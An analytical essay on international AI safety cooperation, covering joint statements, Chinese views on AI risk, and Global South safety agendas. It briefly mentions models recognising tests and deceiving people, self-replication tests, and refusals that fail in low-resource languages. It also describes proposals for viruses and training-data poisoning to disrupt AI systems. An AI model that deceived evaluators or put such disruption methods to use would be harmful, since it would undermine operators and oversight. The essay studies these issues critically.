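- **Systems that undermine oversight.** Evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

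A new guide for policymakers lists priorities under headings that include child safety and mental health, where one task is to prevent sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to affirm a user's harmful beliefs. A companion report sets out ten principles for agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the contributors compare rules from places including the United States, the European Union, Singapore and China. The companion report therefore draws on Chinese policy, although describing a country's rules does not mean adopting its definition of a problem.

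The drafting team also changed, and people at a Chinese institution helped coordinate the writing of the second edition. In 2025, none of the five writing coordinators worked in China. Two were at MIT, one at the Canadian institute Mila and two at Singapore's media and technology regulator. In 2026, the three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, and the four other coordinators included Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia AI. But Concordia AI's business is to explain Chinese safety work to Western audiences and Western work to Chinese ones, and no writing coordinator came from a Chinese university, laboratory or AI company. No one on the steering committee worked in India, Africa or Latin America.

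The new emphasis on open models could have come from Galeev, Concordia AI, Casper or the American-based researcher Rishi Bommasani. Galeev later co-wrote Concordia AI and Zhipu's framework for managing the risks of open models, but AI Safety in China reports that the other three had already organised a workshop on the subject in Paris. The framework also emphasises society's resilience. It appeared four months after the Consensus had made resilience a separate area, so that emphasis may have come from the Consensus.

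### Two other ways to divide the work

The International AI Safety Report deliberately separates advising from writing. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of its expert advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, while Bengio, as chair, and the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. This arrangement keeps governments from removing findings they dislike, which is an advantage in a report on a politically sensitive technology. It also means that a government's nominee can object to the choice of questions but cannot change it.

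Bengio and colleagues used that discretion when they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI. The Indian minister's broader view of safety appears in a foreword, but the writers had already chosen a scope that mostly excludes it.

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus also share writers. The Report lists Ng and Casper as authors, and both coordinated the writing of the second Consensus. Mindermann gave the Report as one of his affiliations when he helped write the first Consensus, which used the Report as a main source. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that separate groups of experts would choose the same priorities. The overlap does not show whether the scientists formed their underlying concerns independently.

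The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are themselves responsible for its annual assessment. The General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. Two of them are Chinese. Song Haitao heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has argued for including the Global South and different cultures in AI governance. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute. He thinks people should discuss AI's opportunities within a framework that accounts for its risks. *AI Safety in China* describes both as focused on applications, capacity-building and institutions, which distinguishes them from the alignment researchers who sign IDAIS statements.

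These members write the panel's reports, but governments set its mandate, which covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks. This matters because governments and researchers rank the problems differently. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the event in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States had called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and it sent only working-level officials to the dialogue. The panel includes members from many more countries than IDAIS does, but it has less support from the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

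### Shaping the list or signing it

One can read this record as evidence that joint drafting lets all sides shape the questions. Yao and Zhang helped found IDAIS, and Chinese institutions have supplied more than a third of its signatories at every listed meeting since the first. Chinese members sat on the committee that prepared the first Singapore draft, and a Beijing organisation supplied one of the three lead writers for the second. Participants can also shape a text by refusing to sign it. If either side would have rejected a statement about attacks by states, that side influenced the London text even if it drafted none of it.

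The sceptical reading is that the meetings collect signatures for an existing list. Western organisations have run every dialogue, the planning committee compiled the first Singapore draft largely from Western sources, and nearly every item in the joint texts has an earlier Western version. The items with a plausible Chinese origin, early-warning thresholds and safety by design, also have documented Western origins.

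The sceptical reading fits the 2023 and 2025 documents better than the 2026 ones, but it proves less than it seems to. Most of the Americans and Britons who attended the Singapore conference did not write the draft either. They commented on it, as the researchers from Tsinghua did. The division between writers and signatories is partly one between a small circle of regular participants, which includes Yao, Zhang, Tse and Ng, and everybody else. An item's Western origin also doesn't show that Chinese participants merely accepted it. Someone who has studied deception for years may propose it for the list without having been the first to describe it.

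Taking part in a dialogue can have effects unrelated to the wording of the document it produces. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's AI safety association to a small group of scientists worried about AI in the late 2010s, and argues that senior Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate policy priority in China by attending international meetings. If that is right, signing a list that others wrote may have given Chinese researchers more influence in Beijing than in the international field.

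The drafts would go a long way towards showing whether participants from Chinese institutions helped to define the problems. For Singapore, the relevant documents are the consultation draft that participants received before the 2025 conference, their written comments, identified by name, and the same papers for 2026. For IDAIS, they are any text the organisers brought to each meeting, the English and Chinese versions at the end of each day, and any minutes. Participants from Chinese institutions helped to define the problems if they asked for changes to what counts as a harm, a cause or an acceptable solution, and the final texts contain those changes. If their comments led only to extra citations and softer adjectives, the sceptics are right that they did not.

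Rejected proposals would be the most useful documents for judging influence. A drafting committee can easily add one more item to a long agenda, so additions are a weak test. A request to drop an item, or to organise the whole list around a different idea of harm, is a stronger test, and the committee's reasons for refusing would show whether it had considered the request seriously. Even complete minutes would not show when a participant kept quiet because they expected a refusal. Only interviews could reveal that.

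## Whether Chinese and Western scientists reached their concern independently

A warning about AI seems more credible when scientists from rival countries sign it together. The argument for giving it extra weight has four premises:

1. Senior scientists in China and the West agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Scientists in rival countries have little reason to copy one another.
3. The two groups therefore formed their views separately.
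4. When two groups reach a conclusion separately, their agreement is better evidence for it than one group's opinion.

### What a second warning adds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real before hearing from any scientist. Suppose also that each group would warn with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the danger is real after one warning, by dividing the probability of a correct warning by the probability of any warning, correct or mistaken:

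> (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 = 43%

If a second group judges for itself and also warns, its probabilities multiply in:

> (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.072 ÷ 0.104 = 69%

Now suppose that the second group copies the first half the time. Once the first group has warned, the second warns with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not:

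> (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.096 ÷ 0.192 = 50%

The second warning therefore adds 26 percentage points if the group judged independently, but only 7 if it copied half the time. If the group always copies, its warning adds nothing. A warning is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not, and a group that copies would repeat a mistaken warning as readily as a correct one.

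### How the concern developed in China

On 7 January 2015, Huang Tiejun of Peking University published a newspaper article asking whether people could build a "super brain". According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier and expected such machines to improve themselves. He was mostly hopeful, but admitted they might turn out to be devils instead of angels. The idea of imitating the brain came from his own field of research. He ended the article with a line from the British mathematician Alan Turing, translated into Classical Chinese.

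Western writing soon reached a wider audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015. That February, a translation of an essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban spread on WeChat, China's main messaging service. William Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), noted the essay's popularity with irritation and told readers of a Chinese computing magazine not to worry.

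In 2018, Huang and another computer scientist, Zhou Zhihua, published differing views on AGI in the journal of the China Computer Federation. Around the same time, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote an essay that treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced it to English readers. Much like Bostrom, Zhao worried that people and machines would compete for resources, and he wanted unlimited energy to prevent this. He also wanted a device that would destroy any system that tried to change its own program. Unlike Bostrom, he called for a new world politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that he had developed further.

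Official analysts cited foreign figures. A white paper on AI *anquan*, excerpted in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), traces public worry about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

In June 2021, Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues at Peking University published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the subject. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people could not control. They wrote that if an AI improved itself in an "intelligence explosion", the result would by default be catastrophic. The request for the work came from within China, as part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI *anquan* and technological self-reliance,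 according to the journal's Chinese record.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worried about present-day systems. He argued that neural networks were fragile and hard to explain, and in a 2022 speech he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Bostrom's argument begins with a machine far more capable than people, so Zhang is the best example of someone who reached a similar concern through different reasoning.

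From 2023, most of the major steps involved foreigners (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*; Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

| Date | Step | From abroad | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Huang signs a call for a six-month pause on the largest models | The letter, from the Future of Life Institute | Huang's support, after years of writing about the subject |
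| May 2023 | Zeng Yi and others sign a one-sentence statement on extinction | The text, from the Center for AI Safety | Signatures from academics and industry leaders |
| June 2023 | The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) holds a full-day forum on frontier safety | Western speakers | The host and many of the speakers |
| October 2023 | Andrew Yao and Xue Lan publish a paper on extreme risks; Chinese scientists attend the first IDAIS meeting | Co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the organisers of IDAIS | Co-authors and two of the four conveners of IDAIS |
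| June 2024 | Panellists at BAAI's conference welcome the idea of a Chinese safety institute | The British and American models; remarks by the physicist Max Tegmark | The conference, and a Chinese safety network announced by Zeng |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign safety commitments | Wording close to commitments made in Seoul | The industry alliance that issued them |
| February 2025 | The China AI Safety and Development Association opens in Paris | The idea of a national safety institute | The member institutions and government support |

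### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The association's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng, and its main public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the government backed the association. But in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some of its members test AI models, but the association mainly represents China abroad.

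Singer and colleagues call it an example of how "international-borne ideas" about AI safety can spread between political systems. That description counts against the independence argument, because an idea that spread from one country to another did not arise separately in both.

However, the founders did not follow every foreign example. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI. A month later, the Chinese association called for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If the founders had only wanted to match the latest foreign institutes, they could have left this out, though they may have had the older British one in mind. Fu also publicly disagreed with Bengio about open models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness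 helps people find faults.

### Shared books and shared careers

Chinese and American computer scientists publish in the same venues and have every reason to use a competitor's good argument, even if their governments have little reason to copy one another. Yao spent thirty years at leading American universities before returning to China in 2004. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, and Zhang Bo spent two years in Illinois.

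The 2021 Peking University paper is the clearest case of shared texts. Fourteen of its 23 references are in Chinese. These include Huang's 2015 article, but others cover subjects such as rocket failures and high-frequency trading. On the dangers of advanced AI, the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also recommends "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for shaping what a system wants.

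Logogram finds the paper's section on human values rambling because it moves from evolutionary algorithms to reinforcement learning, then to agents that accumulate values, and finally to copying a whole brain. Bostrom's book discusses the same methods in the same order, so the authors probably followed his list. Sheehan thinks the paper's arguments were not especially new, and that the paper mattered because of Gao's standing with the Chinese leadership.

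Logogram suggests that Zhou, in Shanghai, may also have borrowed an idea from METR, the American evaluator. He introduced his graph of capability and safety soon after METR published a similar one.

More recent borrowing is easier to measure. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western works on advanced AI, including *AI 2027* and an essay by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of the works probably reached more than a million Chinese readers. Of the 61 items, 85% took no position on the works' arguments, and only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four works. One nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Editors therefore passed on the warning but removed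 much of the material that showed it came from a rival country.

Duff considers this good news because Chinese developers are less likely to build dangerous systems unknowingly. That is a fair conclusion about safety, but readers whom Amodei persuaded add little independent evidence to what Amodei had already said.

Nobody can measure how often Chinese scientists copied Western ones, though Zhang Bo's case suggests they didn't always. If they copied 80% of the time instead of half, the second warning would raise the estimate only from 43% to 45%. The same adjustment applies within the West, where many of the people who warn about AI have also read Bostrom, so a long list of Western signatories is far from a list of independent judgements.

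### Who gets heard

The calculation treats each country's scientists as having one opinion, but joint statements come from people who agreed to attend a meeting or sign a letter. Organisers of a dialogue on catastrophic risk tend to invite people who take the risk seriously, and those who think it is nonsense seldom come.

Suppose China has ten senior AI scientists who judge independently, each with the same probabilities of warning as before. The chance that at least one of them warns is almost 100% if the danger is real and 89% if it is not. If a Western warning has already raised the estimated probability that the danger is real to 43%, learning that at least one of the ten agrees raises it only to 46%. Knowing how many of the ten agree would be much more useful.

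*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars who have raised existential concerns as an influential minority. Collections of quotations are good evidence that such concern exists, but not of how common it is, so they tend to hide that these scholars are a minority. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for example, gathers warnings from Zeng, Yao and others, including Yao's remark that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

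Even people at the same meeting may agree on less than they appear to. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely after Hinton warned a Shanghai audience about superintelligence. Dong, who works at Tsinghua, thinks this "apparent consensus" conceals a paradox in how countries govern AI.

### Reasons to sign and reasons to keep quiet

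Chinese officials worried about exclusion from international rule-making, so they had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not they feared AI. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed the safety association mainly to take part in global discussions. Logogram finds it plausible that some scientists speak about safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted experts, and points out that Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. But most of the statements Logogram cites were in Chinese and on local platforms, so the scientists were probably not trying to impress foreigners.

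Western signatories have motives too. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was no parallel conversation about AI risk in China. A Chinese signature helps Western campaigners answer that objection. Amodei warns about powerful AI and also supports controls on chip exports to China, so a reader in Beijing might suspect that his warnings are meant to support that policy.

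If a group would sign for such political reasons half the time, whatever it believed, the calculation gives 50%, as it did with copying. The result is the same because neither a political motive nor a copied argument depends on whether the danger is real.

According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), Chinese officials promote AI as an engine of growth and may be silencing pessimists, and censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving. American scientists face milder pressures. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which may deter even legal contact with it, and lawmakers have proposed restricting joint AI research with China.

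If censors suppress correct and mistaken warnings equally often, the warnings that get through are as informative as they would be without censorship, but a reader can infer less from an absence of warnings. Superintelligence is not a forbidden subject in China. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng explained to a commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper why safety should come first.

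### Doubters and surveys

William Wang was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, so he counts as American by institution, but he wrote in Chinese for Chinese computer scientists. He called singularity theory, the prediction Urban's essay relied on, junk science because it had no rigorous mathematics, testable measure or repeatable experiment. He added that speech recognisers still failed on strong accents and that machines could hardly translate Chinese into English. His examples are now out of date, but his demand for testable claims was reasonable.

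Other doubts are about timing or politics. Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 warning, said at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility. Zhu Song-Chun, a leading AI researcher in Beijing, argues in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence is not Merely About Tech* that the competition is partly a contest of narratives that undermines other countries' confidence and draws investment to the United States.

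In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese research circles reported broad scepticism in those circles about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that companies there mostly wanted to make money from applications. These are impressions from a few people, and the study describes its international evidence as limited.

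Three surveys give numbers, though none sampled Chinese AI researchers at random. They are *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, May–July 2021 | 1,032 people in China, of whom 14% were AI scholars and 15% AI developers | Does strong AI (human-level AI or superintelligence) pose existential risks to humans? | 68% said yes |
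| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities | How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17% saw an extinction-level threat; 64% did not |
| *Thousands of AI Authors*, 2023 | AI researchers worldwide, grouped by where they took their first degree | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median of 10% for Asia, 5% for North America and for Europe |

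The survey by Zeng and Sun is the most useful evidence on independence because it came before ChatGPT and the 2023 statements, so neither can explain the result. Among 63 participants with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, 72% of those who answered saw an existential risk. But Zeng and Sun circulated the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, and Zeng was already known for his interest in AI ethics. People who worked in AI were less likely to see an existential risk than people in other fields. Most participants (77%) also said that people should develop strong AI.

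The questions differ, so the students' seemingly opposite answers don't necessarily contradict Zeng and Sun's result. Zeng and Sun asked about machines at or above the human level, while only half of the students thought that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. A student who doesn't expect AI to surpass people can dismiss the threat without thinking that superintelligence would be safe. Corvino and Li also warn that fear of the authorities can distort answers. Their respondents were anonymous, but had to give a WeChat ID to receive payment.

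The higher Asian median in the worldwide survey is weak evidence about China. The Asian group covers the whole continent and includes anyone who graduated in Delhi and works in California. Asian graduates also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15%) than North Americans did (10%). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main international AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

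Dissent and silence also count as evidence. With the same starting numbers, one group's warning puts the chance of danger at 43%. If a second, independent group stays silent, the chance falls to 27%, because silence is twice as likely when there is no danger. If political pressure would suppress half of the second group's warnings, the chance falls only to 37%. Chinese silence should therefore reduce a reader's concern somewhat, but less than the same silence would where people could speak freely. Public cheerfulness is also ambiguous. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggests that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders.

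### Separate tests of a shared idea

Scientists can test an idea independently even if they learned it from the same source. The Fudan researchers took most of their self-replication test from OpenAI and Google but reached a different conclusion. Their results are better evidence than another signature on a statement because the experiment could have failed to produce any working copies.

For test results to be independent, they need to come from separate methods as well as separate teams. When Shanghai AI Lab published its first evaluations in 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks they covered and the methods they used were becoming more like those in Britain and the United States. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Using the same software makes results easier to compare, but a fault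 in Inspect could mislead evaluators in London and Shanghai in the same way.

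## Safety problems posed from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America

If a pregnant woman in Malawi uses a local language to tell a chatbot for expectant mothers that her waters have broken, her words may translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water". The chatbot may then fail to recognise that she needs to reach a clinic quickly. Rachel Sibande, a Malawian who works on AI for the Gates Foundation, gave this example at a meeting in Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

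An engineer could classify this failure as distributional shift, since the model was given language that its training hardly covered. Sibande thought that better coverage was not enough and that people also had to redefine "safe" and "harmful" for each society where they use a model. Others from the Global South agree that the existing list of safety problems serves their countries badly, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

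### Omitted harms, catastrophe and capacity

In February 2025, the Brookings Institution in Washington began an essay series called *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, using another name for roughly the countries covered in this section. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) argued that the dominant discussion of AI safety favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already suffer. Okolo also criticised common benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, for relying on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. One suggested remedy was to test models on other countries' examinations, including the West African school certificate and Thailand's medical licensing exam. These tests would measure models' knowledge more fairly, but passing them would not show that a model is safe.

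Contributors to the series wanted different things. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon recommended safety tests in Southeast Asian languages and more training for the region's specialists, so that the region could take a fuller part in existing work. Maia Levy Daniel wanted Latin America to develop both technical safety measures and its own rules. Craig Ramlal wanted the Caribbean to stop being a passive supplier of data. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who wrote about the Pacific islands, rejected more of the existing agenda than the others did, objecting that it puts growth and control above sustainability and sovereignty. He also discussed the environmental impact of AI infrastructure, which would remain even if researchers solved every problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because a perfectly aligned model still needs electricity.

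Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) lists five panellists who presented the series. Three of them did not work in the regions they discussed, but at two American organisations and an Australian university. Of the other two, Ramlal taught at the University of the West Indies, and Grace Chege worked for the ILINA Program, a Kenyan organisation.

ILINA works on the catastrophic risks that Okolo thinks receive too much attention. It runs seminars and fellowships for early-career African safety researchers. At the Delhi summit, it helped run a discussion on catastrophic and dual-use risks, which Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes as underexplored in the region's policy debates. Joanna Wiaterek, ILINA's coordinator Cecil Abungu, and Okolo wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025) for the Brookings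 series. They expect the risks of advanced AI to hit Africa disproportionately hard, and they want African governments to have their own experts.

This view mostly accepts the usual account of the harm, but it can change what counts as an acceptable solution. For example, a developer might release a model that slightly raises the risk of a man-made epidemic, on the grounds that hospitals and vaccine factories could contain an outbreak. That reasoning is much weaker in a country with few hospitals and no vaccine factory, so a safety case that holds for Britain might fail for Malawi.

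Others put access and capacity first. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It fears that developing countries will come to depend on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on these countries' own data.

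In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, dispute the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself. They ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether it helps development projects at all. This is a good objection to simply handing out AI services, but a weaker one to training auditors and buying computers for them, since a country needs both to find out whether a system works.

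Many people hold several of these views at once. Abungu and Wiaterek wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* with Segun, Adams and 21 others. The paper's list of systemic risks includes lost jobs in outsourcing, environmental damage from data centres, and electronic waste. Its five-part plan combines human rights, public education and early-warning systems with an African AI safety institute.

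### The Delhi network's questions

Sibande was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network's name was still unsettled, appearing as "AI Safety Research Network" in the session's title and "AI Safety & Evaluations" in Research ICT Africa's programme. The Global Center on AI Governance confirms that it founded the network with four partners: Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

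Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year. Each comes with a research question, which she stated outright in some cases and implied in others:

- **Language.** How well do models perform in languages other than English? This is already on the usual list.
- **Gender.** What kinds of gender-related harm do AI systems cause, and how should people classify and report them? The usual list covers only fragments, such as sexual images that people make without the subject's consent.
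- **Procurement.** How can governments use their purchases to demand better systems? This is absent from the usual list, which leaves out most policy research.
- **Evaluation.** "What does good evaluation look like?" Research on testing methods is common, but the network will begin with AI's effects on labour markets in the Global South, which are absent.
- **Health.** Do existing language models meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians? Safety researchers test medical answers for danger, but seldom ask whether the answers are useful.

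One speaker, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, described an AI farming adviser that speaks to women in a male voice. She said the voice could make matters worse where violence against women is common and nobody has consulted the community. A benchmark that scores only the text of the advice would miss this harm.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued that "only a handful of institutions should not define what risks are measured". He also wanted AI safety to cover environmental damage, from the mines that supply the hardware to the finished models. He said Kenya was the only country from the Global South in the international network of AI safety institutes. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said that India also had an AI safety institute.

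Thigo suggested that the new network publish a Global South AI safety report with a broad definition of safety. The network announced one in May and plans to publish the first edition in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report will classify harms that depend on local conditions and examine where existing safety frameworks fall short. Thigo may have prompted it, or the organisers may already have had the idea, as they did with regional hubs, which he also suggested. Either way, only people who already agreed with the idea have adopted it so far.

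Company representatives raised two practical objections at the launch. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that testers would have to repeat careful, community-led work for thousands of languages and perhaps millions of cultural settings, and do so again as models change. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT services company, said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and so leave safety out of their financial planning. If he is right, a better definition of harm will change little until a regulator or a large customer insists on it, which is the best argument for the network's work on procurement.

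### Twelve questions from Abu Dhabi

Two months before the Delhi launch, more than 40 experts met at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi to draw up a ten-year research agenda. They discussed questions in groups organized by specialism, refined them in mixed groups, and chose the final twelve by vote. The table lists shortened versions of the questions in AI4GS's *AI for the Global South* and compares each with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the two editions of the Singapore Consensus.

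| | Question | On the usual list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can the next generation become resilient and socially responsible? | Absent |
| 2 | What national, regional and global institutions does the Global South need? | Absent |
| 3 | How should researchers there build a shared network? | Absent |
| 4 | How can people measure AI's real effects as fast as companies deploy it? | Partly, as risk assessment |
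| 5 | How can a "smart latecomer" build its own AI cheaply? | Absent |
| 6 | How can communities control their data from collection to reuse? | Absent |
| 7 | How can communities help to design and evaluate AI that fits their culture? | Partly, as alignment and validation |
| 8 | How can language, dialect and medium stop being a barrier? | Partly, as tests in several languages |
| 9 | How should AI support linked decisions on food, water, energy, climate and health? | Absent |
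| 10 | What would protect informal workers and reduce inequality? | Absent |
| 11 | How does AI change human agency, identity and civic life? | Partly, as manipulation and emotional harm |
| 12 | What science would people need to "disrupt and reshape AI development"? | Its methods appear, but as threats |

Seven of the twelve questions are absent, but this overstates the disagreement. The Abu Dhabi group wanted to increase AI's benefits as well as prevent harm, so some of its questions, such as those about cheap local models, would fall outside even the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. Protecting informal workers is different because it concerns people whom AI may harm. More than two-thirds of workers in the Global South have informal jobs, usually without unemployment insurance or a pension, so losing work to AI could harm them more than it would harm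 an employee in Germany.

Question 12 differs most from the usual list of safety problems. Its premise is that nobody can guarantee that powerful AI will serve humanity, and that the companies most likely to build it are pursuing profit and power. The people affected may therefore need ways to stop a harmful system from outside. Suggestions include viruses that shut AI systems down, false data that sabotages their training, and mass action by users to confuse them.

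Safety researchers already study several of these methods as attacks. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off villagers' payments and they make it collapse by feeding it false data, a robustness researcher counts the collapse as a failure, while someone working on Question 12 may count it as a success. The question also covers AI that has escaped its developers' control. Corrigibility researchers study how developers can keep the ability to switch a system off, whereas Question 12 covers how everyone else could do so if the developers can't or won't.

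A tool for disabling a harmful welfare system would also work on a hospital's system. The contributors accept that disruption must be legal and not interfere with systems that operate ethically, but they do not say who would decide which systems those are. Without an answer, the proposal would give activists and criminals the same tool.

The agenda's contributors are a narrower group than its title suggests. Of the 44 people named, 14 worked at the host university, three at African institutions and two at Latin American ones. None was affiliated with a Southeast Asian institution. Microsoft sponsored the event, and four contributors worked at its research laboratory in India. One of them, Kalika Bali, now co-chairs the Delhi network's safety report with another contributor, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria. The two agendas are therefore not independent evidence of what the Global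 South wants.

### Should a machine maximise the total good?

Some African philosophers have questioned a more basic assumption about what an AI system's goal should be. In *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), Thaddeus Metz of the University of Pretoria objects to programming machines to produce the greatest balance of good over bad. He appeals to values he finds prominent in sub-Saharan ethics, including human dignity, group rights and special duties to family.

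Suppose that a system can deceive one person, at a cost of 10 units of welfare to that person, and give 20 others a benefit of one unit each:

> total change in welfare = 20 × 1 − 10 = +10

A system that maximises total welfare would deceive a person if this benefited others enough. If dignity rules out treating somebody this way, the system must not deceive them, however many others would benefit. Safe RLHF does not solve this problem, because it limits only the average harm of a chatbot's answers, and Metz's view would require protecting each person.

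Duties to family are harder still. Most developers want a chatbot to treat people impartially, but many users may think that a good adviser would help them put their parents first. Engineers could investigate how a system can respect special obligations, which differ from one user to the next, without helping users practise nepotism. Even a system that maximised total welfare perfectly would not resolve this question.

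Western philosophers have attacked utilitarianism for centuries, often on grounds of dignity, so the objection is not uniquely African. Metz expects it to appeal to people from other traditions. He adds a particular set of reasons and a stronger emphasis on family and community. Treating these as the values of all Africans would be an example of Hountondji's "unanimist illusion". ETO's count of safety papers would probably exclude Metz's essay.

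Other African work of this kind concerns the long-term future. Cecil Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, has studied traditional African thought on the subject, according to a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who believe they owe duties to their ancestors as well as their descendants might rank the loss of a culture closer to extinction than Bostrom does, though whether they would is a question for research.

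### Why a refusal learned in English may fail

Language is the only subject in these agendas that the wider field has clearly taken up. The technical problem comes from how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns from text in many languages, and part of what it learns in one carries over to the others. Developers then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples, mostly in English or a handful of other major languages.

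Pre-training may give a model enough Zulu to answer a dangerous request, while its safety examples contain too little Zulu for it to recognise that it should refuse. A model that could not process Zulu would be fairly harmless, because its answer would be useless. The risk is greatest when the model can answer the request but not recognise the danger, so a model can become more dangerous in a language as its command of that language improves, until its safeguards also improve.

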